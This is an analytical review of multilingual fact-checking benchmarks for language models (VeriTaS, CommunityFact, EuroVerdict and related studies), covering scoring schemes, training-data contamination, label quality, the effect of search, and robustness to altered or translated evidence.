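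This scheme can represent half-truths, which FactSpan counted as false and Qazi and colleagues left out. But VeriTaS contains very few of them, with only 192 claims given a negative score for completeness. Only 94 claims have an overall verdict of "not enough information". A model could therefore miss every misleading omission and unsettled claim with almost no effect on its score.

To validate the panel, Rothermel and colleagues recruited 12 people with a background in computer science and 24 crowd workers who had passed a screening test. At least two of them read each claim's fact-check and scored the claim by the same procedure as the panel. The panel and the human annotators agreed on whether a claim was acceptable, unacceptable or undecided for 97.5% of 204 claims. Agreement was only 72.8% on whether an image or video was authentic, because it is hard to say, for instance, whether an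 unedited recording of a staged scene counts as fake.

These results show that the models can read a fact-check and convert its conclusion into a score, but not that the fact-check was right, since the annotators read the same articles. The reported agreement may also somewhat overstate agreement across the whole benchmark, because the researchers dropped human scores that were more than 1 apart. The first round of validation covered nine languages, so there is little evidence about how well the panel reads fact-checks in rarer languages.

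It is also unclear how much a panel improves on a single model. On 66 claims, the mean squared error against the human scores was 0.042 for the panel and 0.086 for GPT-5.2 alone. But with so few claims, one reversed verdict adds about 0.06 to the error, so a single claim could account for the difference.

### Rewriting false claims into true ones

Rothermel and colleagues wanted half the claims in each quarter to be true, but only about 0.3% of the records yield a claim acceptable as it stands. So they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correct about 32,000 false claims, using the panel's explanation of what was wrong. For example, the German claim that Muslim prayers were compulsory at a Catholic school might become a claim that pupils there do not have to join in the prayers.

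Other models then judged whether each "rectified" claim was something people might plausibly share, and rejected 23%. The panel rescored the rest. A rectified claim replaces its original, so the benchmark doesn't contain both a false and a true version of the same statement.

Because of the 50:50 split, a model can't do well by always answering "false", as it could on FactSpan and most other collections of fact-checks. However, nearly all the true claims are artificial. To test whether this matters, Rothermel and colleagues used all 147 true claims that people had actually made, about 1% of the true claims in the benchmark. If rectified claims had a recognisable style, models should do better on them than on these originals. The table shows the mean squared error, where lower is better.

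| Model | True, original | True, rectified | False, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.577 | 0.460 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.349 |

Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on original and rectified true claims. GPT-5.2, which had written many of the rectified claims, had a smaller error on them than on the originals but lower accuracy (66% against 71%). So there is no clear sign that either model exploited the style of the rectified claims. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that a model fine-tuned on older quarters might still learn to do so.

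The table also shows that the balance of true and false claims affects which model scores higher. GPT-5.2 was better than Gemini 3 Pro at rejecting false claims but worse at accepting true ones. GPT-5.2 would have scored clearly higher on the natural mix of fact-checkers' claims, almost all of which are false. With equal numbers of false and rectified claims, Gemini 3 Pro scores slightly higher.

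### What a mean squared error of 0.04 means

A completely flipped verdict, such as −1 instead of 1, has a squared error of 4. If a model flips a share f of the verdicts this way and gets the rest exactly right, its mean squared error (MSE) is 4f, so an MSE of 0.04 corresponds to one flipped verdict in 100.

The same MSE can also come from many small errors. A model that answered 2/3 for every true claim and −2/3 for every false one would always get the sign right, but its MSE would be 1/9, or about 0.11. A model that reversed one verdict in 40 and got the rest exactly right would have a lower MSE, 0.10.

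Answering "not enough information" on a claim that is clearly true or false carries a penalty of 1. A firm verdict carries an expected penalty of 4(1 − p), where p is the probability that the verdict is correct. A model that chooses only between these two options therefore does best by giving the verdict when it is more than 75% sure. The scheme from the previous section gives the same threshold if the penalty for a wrong verdict is three times the reward for a correct one.

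A model can also give an intermediate score. If it is 80% sure that a claim is true, a score of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.80, while a score of 0.6 has one of 0.64. MSE therefore rewards models for expressing their uncertainty accurately, which exact matching of labels can't do.

### Results with and without search

On claims from the first quarter of 2026, search reduced the MSE of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.453 to 0.183. This is equivalent to going from about one flipped verdict in nine to about one in 22. Rothermel and colleagues regard an MSE of 0.10 as good.

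The researchers also tested eight models on a smaller set with 100 claims from each quarter. The results are mostly for older claims, which many of the models may have seen in training. In the search condition, models could make up to five searches per claim.

| Model | MSE without search | MSE with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.309 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.158 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.363 | 0.305 |
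| GPT-5.2 | 0.520 | 0.325 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.525 | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o | 0.565 | 0.609 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.600 | 0.267 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.735 | 0.641 |

Search helped every model except GPT-4o. It cut the errors of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, by about half, and with search both did better than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Ranking the models by accuracy would change the order somewhat. Each model was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

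With search, Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the newest quarter (0.183) than on the set covering all years (0.305), although new claims should be harder. One possible reason is that relevant pages about recent events are easier to find. Another is that the benchmark changed. For the first quarter of 2026, Rothermel and colleagues improved their tool for downloading images and videos, which raised the share of claims that have them, and switched to newer Gemini models for rewriting claims. Comparing scores from different quarters therefore requires care.

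To test whether the choice of rewriting model matters, the researchers regenerated 689 claims from late 2025 with Gemini models instead of GPT models and had the same panel score both versions. The scores hardly differed (a mean squared error of 0.007), which suggests that changing the rewriting model has little effect on the verdicts. This is reassuring because the benchmark's builders will have to replace its models every year or so.

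VeriTaS does less to make languages comparable, because its claims are native rather than parallel. Rothermel and colleagues balance true and false claims within each quarter, but don't describe doing so within each language. Most languages also have only a few claims per quarter. AFP sometimes publishes the same fact-check in several languages, and the researchers don't remove these duplicates, so someone could collect them into a small parallel set of real claims.

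### Larger errors after the cutoff

Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search on claims up to the end of 2025, and every model made larger errors on claims from after its own knowledge cutoff. The average MSE rose from about 0.6 to above 0.8. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from below 0.4 to above 0.6, an increase equivalent to one more flipped verdict in every 20 claims.

FactSpan showed the opposite, and a growing share of false claims was a likely cause. That cannot explain the VeriTaS result, because half the claims in every quarter are true. It is also unlikely that claims simply became harder, since that would have affected all the models at the same time, and they have different cutoffs. Videos became more common over the years, but errors also rose on claims without images or videos. VeriTaS is therefore the best evidence so far that closed-book scores on older claims overestimate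 how well models will do on new ones.

For the same reason, Rothermel and colleagues consider only the most recent quarter suitable for reliable comparisons. VeriTaS won the Best Resource Paper Award in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. At that time, *Best Paper Awards for hessian.AI Researchers* still described it as having 25,000 claims. Those claims date from March 2026 or earlier, so a model with a later training cutoff may already have seen even the newest ones.

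### A new claim that old facts can settle

Even a claim made after a model's training cutoff may not be entirely new to it. In November 2025, a Facebook post asserted that Barron Trump, the US president's youngest son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The post could not have been in the training data of any model trained before then. But senators must be at least 30, under a rule from 1787, and Barron Trump was born in March 2006. A model that has learned both facts can infer that he would be too young.

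He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how common such cases are. They call a claim contaminated for a given model if the model already knows enough of the evidence that human fact-checkers used. Because they considered VeriTaS not to be openly available at the time, they built a similar benchmark, ClaimReview2025Q4, from 901 English claims that appeared between October and December 2025. Their test has three steps:

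1. The model writes a fact-checking article about the claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts the individual pieces of evidence from this article and from the one by the human fact-checker.
3. A program pairs the two sets of evidence so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then divides this total by the number of pieces in the human article.

Suppose the human article contains four pieces of evidence, and their best matches in the model's article have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The claim's score is the average of these, 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. One compares the words, with a threshold of 0.25, and two use models that compare meanings, with a threshold of 0.6. They counted a claim as contaminated if it reached all three thresholds.

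By this standard, between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims were contaminated, depending on the model. Some of these claims are about old facts, such as whether an English town cancelled its fireworks in 2022 for the sake of a walrus. Others, like the one about Barron Trump, require the model to combine several facts.

The researchers ran the same test on 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a widely used English benchmark whose claims date from 2020 or earlier. Every model had higher average scores on these older claims, by 3 to 5 percentage points for word similarity and 6 to 11 points for similarity of meaning. New claims therefore reduce contamination, but by less than one might expect from a five-year gap.

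### How well does the test detect contamination?

To set the thresholds for meaning, two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking judged 180 claims. They agreed on 97.8% of them, but the two automatic measures matched their judgements only 75.6% and 82.2% of the time. If about a quarter of the claims were contaminated, a program that never flagged any would also match about three-quarters of the time. Requiring all three measures to agree probably removes many false alarms, but He and colleagues don't report how accurate the combined rule is.

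GPT-4o mini, with a cutoff in October 2023, had more contaminated claims (22.97%) than GPT-5.2, with a cutoff in August 2025 (17.09%). This result is particularly hard to explain, because GPT-5.2 should have more if the test mainly detected knowledge of recent events. The models' writing habits may play a part, since a longer article gives the program more statements to choose from, which can raise the score but never lower it.

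Two sentences can also be similar and still contradict each other. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in an earlier test, reported in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*. They had models write a passage about each claim, then asked GPT-4o mini whether the benchmark's evidence supported any sentence in it. For FEVER, the source of most Poly-FEVER claims, at least one sentence was supported for 69% to 84% of the claims, depending on the model and the prompt. For AVeriTeC, the share was 37% to 68%. These shares are not comparable with those of He and colleagues, because a single supported sentence was enough, but they strengthen the suspicion that many correct answers on Poly-FEVER are recall.

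A third method tests whether a model's verdicts depend on real names, rather than what the model can write from memory. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) use claims that a language model generates from each month's English-language news. They give the tested model each claim with evidence, then replace the real names in both with invented ones. A model that relies only on the evidence should reach the same verdict either way. Their indicator is the fall in performance multiplied by the share of verdicts that change, times 100. If accuracy drops from 80% to 75% and 10% of the verdicts change, the result is 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.5. A model whose verdicts don't depend on the names scores 0. This method can't be used for closed-book tests, because a model can't have learned the age of an invented person.

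### How much does contamination change the scores?

He and colleagues then used DEFAME to test the six models with search. In DEFAME, a language model plans its own web and image searches before giving a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough evidence. The table compares each model's results on its contaminated claims and on all other claims.

| Model | Contaminated claims | Macro-F1, contaminated | Macro-F1, others | Accuracy, contaminated | Accuracy, others |
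|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 56.4 | 46.8 | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 61.1 | 52.5 | 71.4% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.1% | 61.2 | 49.9 | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 54.8 | 52.6 | 57.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 29.3% | 57.5 | 47.2 | 74.6% | 63.7% |

Every model did better on its contaminated claims, although the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. The largest gap was 11.34 points, for Gemini 3 Flash, and He and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate macro-F1 by this much.

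The effect on a model's overall score is much smaller, because most of the claims are not contaminated. For Qwen, 29.3% of claims are contaminated, and its accuracy is 10.9 points higher on these than on the rest, which raises its overall accuracy by about 0.293 × 10.9 = 3.2 points. The same calculation gives 1.0 to 2.4 points for the other models.

The changes in ranking are also less dramatic than they appear. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on contaminated claims, and GPT-5.2 had the highest on the rest. But each model has its own set of contaminated claims, so the ranking on those compares results on different claims. On the uncontaminated claims, the top three models are within about 0.3 points of each other. By accuracy, removing the contaminated claims would swap only the fifth and sixth models, which are nearly tied.

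The contaminated claims may also be easier, which would explain part of the gap. He and colleagues checked that they resemble the others in topic and style, but this is weak evidence that they are equally difficult. Many web pages discuss a law from 1986, so even a model that had never heard of it could probably check a claim about it with a search. The search records fit both explanations equally well. Qwen turned to a different aspect of the topic less often for contaminated claims (0.89 times per claim, compared with 1.24 for the others), perhaps because it knew what to look for, or perhaps because the first search was enough. A better comparison would use claims that are contaminated for one model but not for another, so that both face the same difficulty.

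The researchers tested all six models on the 154 claims that stayed below every threshold for every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with a macro-F1 of 55.9, and GPT-4o mini came last with 39.1. Only 19 of these claims are true, so the ranking is fragile. Always answering "refuted" would have been right 68% of the time, more often than any model was, though its macro-F1 would have been only 27.

### Contamination or useful knowledge?

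Working out a verdict from older facts can reasonably be seen as a skill rather than a flaw in the test. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* treats judging claims without a search as a separate task, since searching takes time and can turn up irrelevant or misleading pages. Human fact-checkers also reason from old facts. For example, Schenk (2025) put the age rule first in *Fact Check*, his article on the Barron Trump claim for the website Lead Stories.

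He and colleagues reply in advance that fact-checking systems are mainly for emerging events, about which there is little or no public evidence. A model that can skip the search hasn't shown that it can handle such events. The Barron Trump claim supports this point better than their summary of it does. The age rule doesn't show that the claim is false, because a 19-year-old can announce a candidacy without being eligible. Schenk therefore also looked up the hashtag that had supposedly spread around the world and found only four posts since Trump's last birthday, none of them about the Senate. He found no news reports of the announcement and identified the source as a Vietnamese operation that produces fake stories. A model that stops at the age rule reaches the right verdict without checking whether the announcement took place.

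Whether to remove such claims depends on what the score is for. If next quarter's claims are similar, about a fifth of them will again be largely answerable from older knowledge, so including them gives a fair estimate of how a model will do on fact-checkers' everyday work. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring how well a model investigates something truly new. Memorised verdicts differ from useful background knowledge because they help only with claims that someone has already checked. The test of He and colleagues doesn't separate the two, but a late enough publication date mostly does, and VeriTaS provides that.

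This problem may affect the rectified claims in VeriTaS more than the claims that He and colleagues tested. A corrected version of the Barron Trump claim could state that he will be too young for the Senate in 2028, which a model can confirm from the two old facts alone. Applying the test separately to the rectified and original claims would show whether such cases are common.

The test also covered only English, so it is unknown whether contamination differs between languages. Suppose 25% of the English claims in a benchmark were contaminated but only 10% of the Hindi ones, and accuracy was 10 points higher on contaminated claims in both languages. Contamination would then add 2.5 points to the English score and 1 point to the Hindi score, widening the gap by 1.5 points. That is small compared with many of the language gaps in earlier benchmarks, but the effect could be larger in closed-book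 tests, where the model cannot search for evidence. Contamination would be difficult to compare across languages, because a model that writes poor Hindi may fail to reproduce evidence it knows, making the Hindi claims appear less contaminated than they are.

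## CommunityFact (2026): claims from X's Community Notes in five languages

*COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) takes its claims from Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write for posts they find misleading. FactSpan, VeriTaS and the dataset of Qazi and colleagues all depend on professional fact-checkers instead. COMMUNITYFACT has 15,992 claims, 9,970 true and 6,022 false. Nearly half are in English, and the rest are in Japanese, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

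People on X already ask a language model to check posts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 requests to Grok, the chatbot built into X, from March to May 2025. Most were not in English, and in 17.8% of the requests, users asked Grok to verify something. But the posts that users asked about overlapped little with those that received notes, so a model's score on CommunityFact may not show how well it answers the questions people ask.

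### How a note comes to count as helpful

Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out the algorithm behind this. It models each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and f_u × f_n is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. i_n is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint, and it must be high for the note to appear. If 100 left-wing raters praise a note and 100 right-wing raters reject it, f_u × f_n can account for nearly all of these ratings, so i_n stays low and the note stays hidden.

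X displayed only 10.0% of 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status as more ratings came in. Because a note's status can change, Singh and colleagues took notes written in 2025 and checked their status in an archive from late March 2026, which gave even the newest notes about three months for their status to settle.

The researchers then removed notes about images and videos and kept the five most common languages, which cover 90.1% of the remaining helpful notes. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the notes by topic and kept only those about politics and finance. After dropping posts that were unavailable or in a different language from their note, they had 11,545 post-note pairs.

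### From notes to labelled claims

GPT-5.5 also extracted the claims and assigned the labels. A claim is labeled false if the post asserted it and the note refutes it, and true if the note asserts or confirms it. The prompt calls for one of each where possible. In one example in the prompt, a post says that the bank JPMorgan Chase disclosed $4.875 billion in silver losses in a filing of 27 December 2025. According to the note, no such filing exists, and the bank's latest one, from 8 December, doesn't mention silver. The alleged disclosure becomes a false claim, and the statement about the 8 December filing becomes a true one.

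The published benchmark contains these rewritten claims but not the posts, so it stays usable when users delete their posts. It also includes the links from each note.

In-house annotators checked 361 examples. They found every label consistent with its note, and their own judgement of the facts agreed with the label for 90.3% of the examples. Singh and colleagues describe three causes of disagreement:

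- GPT-5.5 sometimes changed the claim slightly, for instance from "the highest" to "among the highest".
- Some claims depend on a contested framing, such as the status of Kashmir.
- Some notes address the context of a claim without settling the claim itself.

The annotators could see the note and its label while they judged the facts, so true agreement may be somewhat lower. Separate crowd workers found the label consistent with the note for 90.9% of 309 examples, compared with 100% in the in-house check. If about one label in ten is wrong or debatable, a perfect fact-checker would score only about 90%, and small differences between models near that score mean little.

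Singh and colleagues held out the latest claims in each language and topic as a test set, 3,578 in all. They left the other 12,414 for training, although they trained no models themselves. The cutoff dates vary. By their counts, the test set has the latest 8% of the English claims about politics but the latest 43% of the Portuguese ones. If claims arrived evenly through 2025, these English test claims date from December and the Portuguese ones from late July onwards. A model may therefore have seen more of the Portuguese stories in training, which would inflate its Portuguese score.

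### Reasoning helps some models, search helps more

Singh and colleagues gave ten models each claim in its original wording, along with its date. Seven models ran closed-book only, two of them both with and without explicit reasoning. The other three also ran with web search, and then with web search plus the links from the note. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

| Model | Closed-book | With reasoning | With search | With search and the note's links |
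|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 69.93 | – | – | – |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 63.74 | – | – | – |
| EuroLLM-22B | 59.23 | – | – | – |
| EuroLLM-9B | 46.46 | – | – | – |
| Ministral-8B | 36.74 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.68 | 61.15 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.83 | 58.92 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.01 | 66.97 | 78.13 | 77.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.85 | 71.58 | 83.80 | 85.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.09 | 54.81 | 75.59 | 77.07 |

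The lowest scores on CommunityFact are no better than a model would get by always answering "true". The test set has 2,246 true claims and 1,332 false ones, so that strategy would get an F1 of 77.1 for "true" and 0 for "false", which average to a macro-F1 of 38.6. GPT-5-nano scored 38.09 without reasoning or search, and Ministral-8B scored 36.74.

Singh and colleagues don't report separate scores for true and false claims, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-nano favored "true" or "false". Its score of 38.6 doesn't mean it answered "true" every time, because a model that accepted only one true claim in nine and called everything else false would get the same score.

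Reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5-nano and Grok-4.3 by about 17 and 18 points but lowered those of Gemini and both Qwen models. The two that improved had started with the lowest closed-book scores of the five. Some of their gain may come from a better balance between "true" and "false" answers rather than from working out more of the facts. DeVerna and colleagues found smaller effects on PolitiFact claims. Where reasoning helped, it added about 6 points on average, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it lowered the score by 3.

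Search helped all three models that could use it, adding 11 points for Gemini, 12 for Grok and 21 for GPT-5-nano. These gains are measured against the reasoning column because the search runs seem to have included reasoning. By contrast, DeVerna and colleagues had found that search made earlier Gemini models worse, but those models almost never cited a web page, so they may hardly have used the search tool.

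Singh and colleagues conclude that even the weakest model with search beats every model without it, and that frontier models can't reach this level from memory. The first conclusion holds for the overall scores but not for every language and topic. On French finance claims, GPT-5-nano with search scored 59.45, while Grok-4.3 scored 76.69 with reasoning but no search. The second conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since the test included few strong models. In the VeriTaS tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro without search made smaller errors than GPT-5.2 with it.

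The size of the gain from search is also uncertain. The prompt gives the claim's date, but the paper doesn't mention blocking pages published after that date or the note itself. A model could therefore have found the correction that produced the label. Grok-4.3 may have been the most likely to find it, because it drew heavily on social media.

### Which sources the models chose

Singh and colleagues compared the websites the models cited with those in the helpful notes. For English claims about politics, note writers often linked to the US Justice Department, Congress and the *Guardian*. For finance they often used CNBC, Reuters and Walmart's corporate site, and for both topics they used Wikipedia and X. The overlap score in the table runs from 0 to 1. In cells with two figures, the first is for ordinary search and the second for search with the note's links.

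| Model | Overlap with the notes' websites | Links per claim | Change in macro-F1 from the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.62 / 0.94 | 21.9 / 13.9 | +1.97 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.13 / 0.56 | 1.0 / 1.4 | +1.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.04 / 0.02 | 3.8 / 2.5 | −0.67 |

Note writers cited about 1.9 links each. When the prompt included the note's links, Grok cited fewer pages and GPT-5-nano cited more, and both improved. Gemini's sources became only slightly more similar to the note writers' sources, and its score fell slightly, though not significantly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains come from consulting sources people find helpful.

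Three models are a weak basis for a causal claim. Giving a model a list of links will usually raise its overlap with that list, whether or not the links improve its judgement. The labels also come from the same notes as the links, so if a note takes a debatable view, its links may lead the model to the same view, which the benchmark counts as an improvement.

Gemini's low overlap may partly reflect how the researchers recorded its sources, because many of its links pointed to Google search pages, which don't show which results the model read. Raters judged whole notes, not individual links, so to show that raters prefer certain sources, the researchers would have to compare helpful notes with unhelpful ones on similar posts.

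The sources models typically cite also depend on the claims. When DeVerna and colleagues tested GPT models with search on PolitiFact claims, the models cited fact-checking sites most often, and 44% to 46% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. Most of the cited sites had high reliability ratings, but they leaned left politically, even when PolitiFact was excluded.

### Can a model guess the label from the wording?

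Most false claims in CommunityFact came from posts on X, and many true ones came from corrections, so the two may differ in style. One false example in the paper, that 55 million people are living in the United States on US visas, sounds like a viral post. A true example, that British consumers can submit claims over mis-sold car finance themselves for free, sounds like advice from a consumer website. A model could use this difference to tell true claims from false ones without using any facts about visas or car finance.

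Singh and colleagues don't report a test for such clues. They prompt GPT-5.5 to write true and false claims at the same level of detail, which should remove differences in length but not in tone or subject. A simple check would be to train a small classifier on the text of the training claims alone, as Gupta and Srikumar did for X-FACT, and see how well it does on the test set.

Aya-Expanse-32B had the best score of any model without reasoning or search, although it came out in 2024, before any of the notes were written. It can't have known the news behind claims from late 2025. It may have relied on older facts, which can settle some new claims, as the age rule did for the rumour about Barron Trump. But its score also gives some reason to suspect that the wording of the claims helped.

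Such clues could also distort comparisons between languages. On claims about politics, EuroLLM-22B scored 71.21 in Japanese and only 54.75 in English, which is odd for a model built mainly for European languages. The Japanese claims may have been easier, or their wording more revealing. The volunteers also differ. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, found that Japanese contributors were far more likely than average to have their notes rated helpful. Because the benchmark uses separate claims in each language, it can't show which of these explanations is right.

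### Labels from raters on one platform

The notes X displays are probably quite accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Missing notes are a bigger problem for a benchmark than inaccurate ones.

CommunityFact excludes even correct notes if raters with different views don't agree on them. ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that raters often struggle to agree on notes for politically charged posts. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts were also more likely to disappear after X had displayed them. The same was true of notes on posts by left-leaning authors compared with those on posts by right-leaning authors. The politics claims in CommunityFact therefore probably underrepresent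 the most divisive falsehoods, and a high score on them is little evidence of how a model handles the falsehoods left out.

Organised voting can also remove notes. The Tow Center reported in the Columbia Journalism Review that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note on one of the channel operator's posts on X. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. The Tow Center found at least twenty other similar appeals by that channel and another. If such a campaign succeeds before the archive date, the claim never reaches the benchmark.

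X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found that AI writers' share of all notes rose from 0.2% that month to 5.6% in December. Raters liked AI-written notes better than average, so AI writers produced about 11% of the notes rated helpful in December, by Indicator's count. Most of CommunityFact's labels from 2025 therefore still come from people, but people's share is lower in the last weeks of the year, which supply many of the test claims.

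Singh and colleagues designed their pipeline so that anyone can rerun it on newer notes, but a release based on notes from 2026 would include many written by AI. In June 2026, a single AI writer, which X's own team built on Grok models, produced 52% of the notes rated helpful. People still rate the notes, but Grok's score on such a benchmark would partly measure how often it agrees with other Grok models. X's public data identifies the AI accounts, so researchers could exclude their notes or report results for them separately.

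## EuroVerdict (2025) and translation studies: the language of the claim and of the evidence

A model that checks a Greek claim may have to read evidence in Greek, English or both, and if its Greek is poor, this can affect how it handles the claim, the evidence or its own answer. *EuroVerdict* (Russo, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) helps researchers study these effects by pairing each of its 1,642 claims with a fact-checking article. The claims are in German, Greek, English, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish and Romanian, with about 200 per language.

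Two professional fact-checkers per language, all native speakers, picked the claims from Google's database of fact-checks. For each claim, they wrote a "verdict", which explains in 35 words on average what is wrong with the claim, and added links to further evidence. One claim is that Donald Trump was *Time* magazine's Person of the Year for 2023. In the verdict, the fact-checkers point out that the pictured cover is from 2016 and that the magazine chose Taylor Swift for 2023.

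The fact-checkers kept only claims rated false, partly false or missing context, so EuroVerdict has no true claims. This suits its main purpose, testing how well a model explains why a claim is wrong, but makes the benchmark much less suitable for testing whether a model can tell true claims from false ones.

Russo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write explanations in the language of the claim, using articles either in their original language or machine-translated into English. Without fine-tuning, the overlap in wording with the fact-checkers' explanations was 0.325 for original articles and 0.302 for translated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this drop minimal. But fact-checkers who rated the explanations from 1 to 5 scored them considerably higher with original articles, at an average of 4.10, than with translated ones, at 3.27. These averages are consistent with samples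 of only about 16 and 22 explanations.

In another test, the model also had to label each claim true or false. It answered "false" for about 96% of the 245 test claims, whether or not the article was translated. This is a poor measure of its ability, because the prompt introduced each claim as misleading and the article contained the fact-checker's conclusion.

### Four ways to damage the evidence

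Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, used EuroVerdict to see how models cope with bad evidence. The test has 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. GPT-4o mini removed the sentences that stated or strongly implied a verdict from each fact-checking article, and the rest served as gold evidence. Shah then damaged this evidence in four ways:

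- Random drop: delete randomly chosen sentences.
- Targeted drop: delete the sentences most similar to the claim.
- Misleading edit: change details in the sentences most similar to the claim.
- Replacement mix: swap sentences for random ones in the same language.

Each alteration had two versions, one affecting 40% of the sentences and the other 70%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B used the evidence to label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The table shows their accuracy with unaltered evidence.

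| Language | Claims labelled "refuted" (of 190) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 181 | 80.00% | 58.42% |
| German | 109 | 70.53% | 63.68% |
| Greek | 161 | 24.74% | 46.84% |
| Romanian | 171 | 17.89% | 34.21% |

Shah writes that accuracy covers only the claims labelled "refuted", but the figures don't fit this. Llama's 70.53% in German equals 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 German claims are labelled "refuted". "Accuracy" therefore seems to be the share of all 190 claims that the model called refuted. If so, a perfect model would score 57% in German, and Llama's higher score includes at least 25 wrong answers.

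The drop from English to Romanian also has several possible causes besides the amount of training data. The claims differ between languages, and across all of EuroVerdict the Romanian articles average 1,357 words, compared with 567 for the English ones. GPT-4o mini may also have missed more verdict sentences in one language than in another.

The wording of the task matters too. In the true-or-false test by Russo and colleagues, Llama labelled only eight claims true across all languages when it had the original articles, so it must have labelled at least 22 of the 30 Romanian claims false. With four options and no hint that the claim was misleading, the same model labelled only 18% of Shah's Romanian claims refuted.

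Misleading edits reduced accuracy the most. They cut Llama's English accuracy from 80.00% to 22.11% in the 40% version and 16.84% in the 70% version. In German, its accuracy fell to 30.53% and 24.21%, respectively. Among the other alterations at the 40% level, Llama's accuracy was 55.79% with targeted drop in English, and 49.47% with random drop and 66.84% with replacement mix in German.

Shah reports larger losses in the lower-resource languages, but Llama's results for misleading edits show the opposite when measured in percentage points. Llama lost 63 points in English and 46 in German, while its starting scores in Greek and Romanian were so low that it could lose at most 25 and 18 points, respectively.

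Not all of these losses are clearly failures, because the prompt told the models to base their reasoning on the evidence supplied. If an edit made the article about *Time* magazine name Trump instead of Swift as the choice for 2023, a model that followed its instructions would answer "supported". If the crucial sentences were missing, "not enough evidence" would be a sensible reply. The experiment still shows that whoever controls the evidence can largely control the verdict, which is a serious weakness in a tool that reads whatever a search returns.

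### Why the judges' scores fell more slowly

Two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, scored each response from 1 to 5 on five criteria: avoiding political bias, avoiding sociocultural bias, avoiding linguistic bias, logic, and use of evidence. With the 70% misleading edits, DeepSeek's average total for Llama in English fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. Shah suggests that automatic judges underestimate the damage.

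The scoring scheme probably explains most of the difference. Even the worst possible response gets 5 points, and three of the five scores concern bias, which has little to do with whether an article is accurate. The judges also saw the damaged evidence and did not check the claim against outside knowledge, so a response that faithfully followed a false article could earn good marks for logic and use of evidence.

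Shah's own ratings support this explanation. Before looking at the judges' scores, Shah used the same scheme to rate Llama's responses to 60 claims, 15 per language. For the English claims, Shah's average fell from 17.7 to 13.3 with misleading edits, while DeepSeek's fell from 19.3 to 15.8 and GPT-4.1's from 18.8 to 14.7. Like the judges' scores, Shah's fell far less steeply than accuracy, so replacing the automatic judges with people would have changed the result only a little.

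### Translating the claim, the evidence or both

Shah also had GPT-4o mini translate the Greek and Romanian claims into English. Accuracy with undamaged evidence rose for both models:

| Claims | Llama, original | Llama, translated | Qwen, original | Qwen, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 24.74% | 64.21% | 46.84% | 51.05% |
| Romanian | 17.89% | 50.53% | 34.21% | 42.63% |

Translation closed 71% of Llama's gap between Greek and English and 53% of its gap between Romanian and English. Qwen gained much less, and its improvement in Greek amounts to eight claims, which could be chance. Shah attributes part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation. But the English scores come from different claims, so even perfect translations might not close the gap. Llama may also be more likely to answer "refuted" in English, which would raise its score whether or not its comprehension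 of the claims improved.

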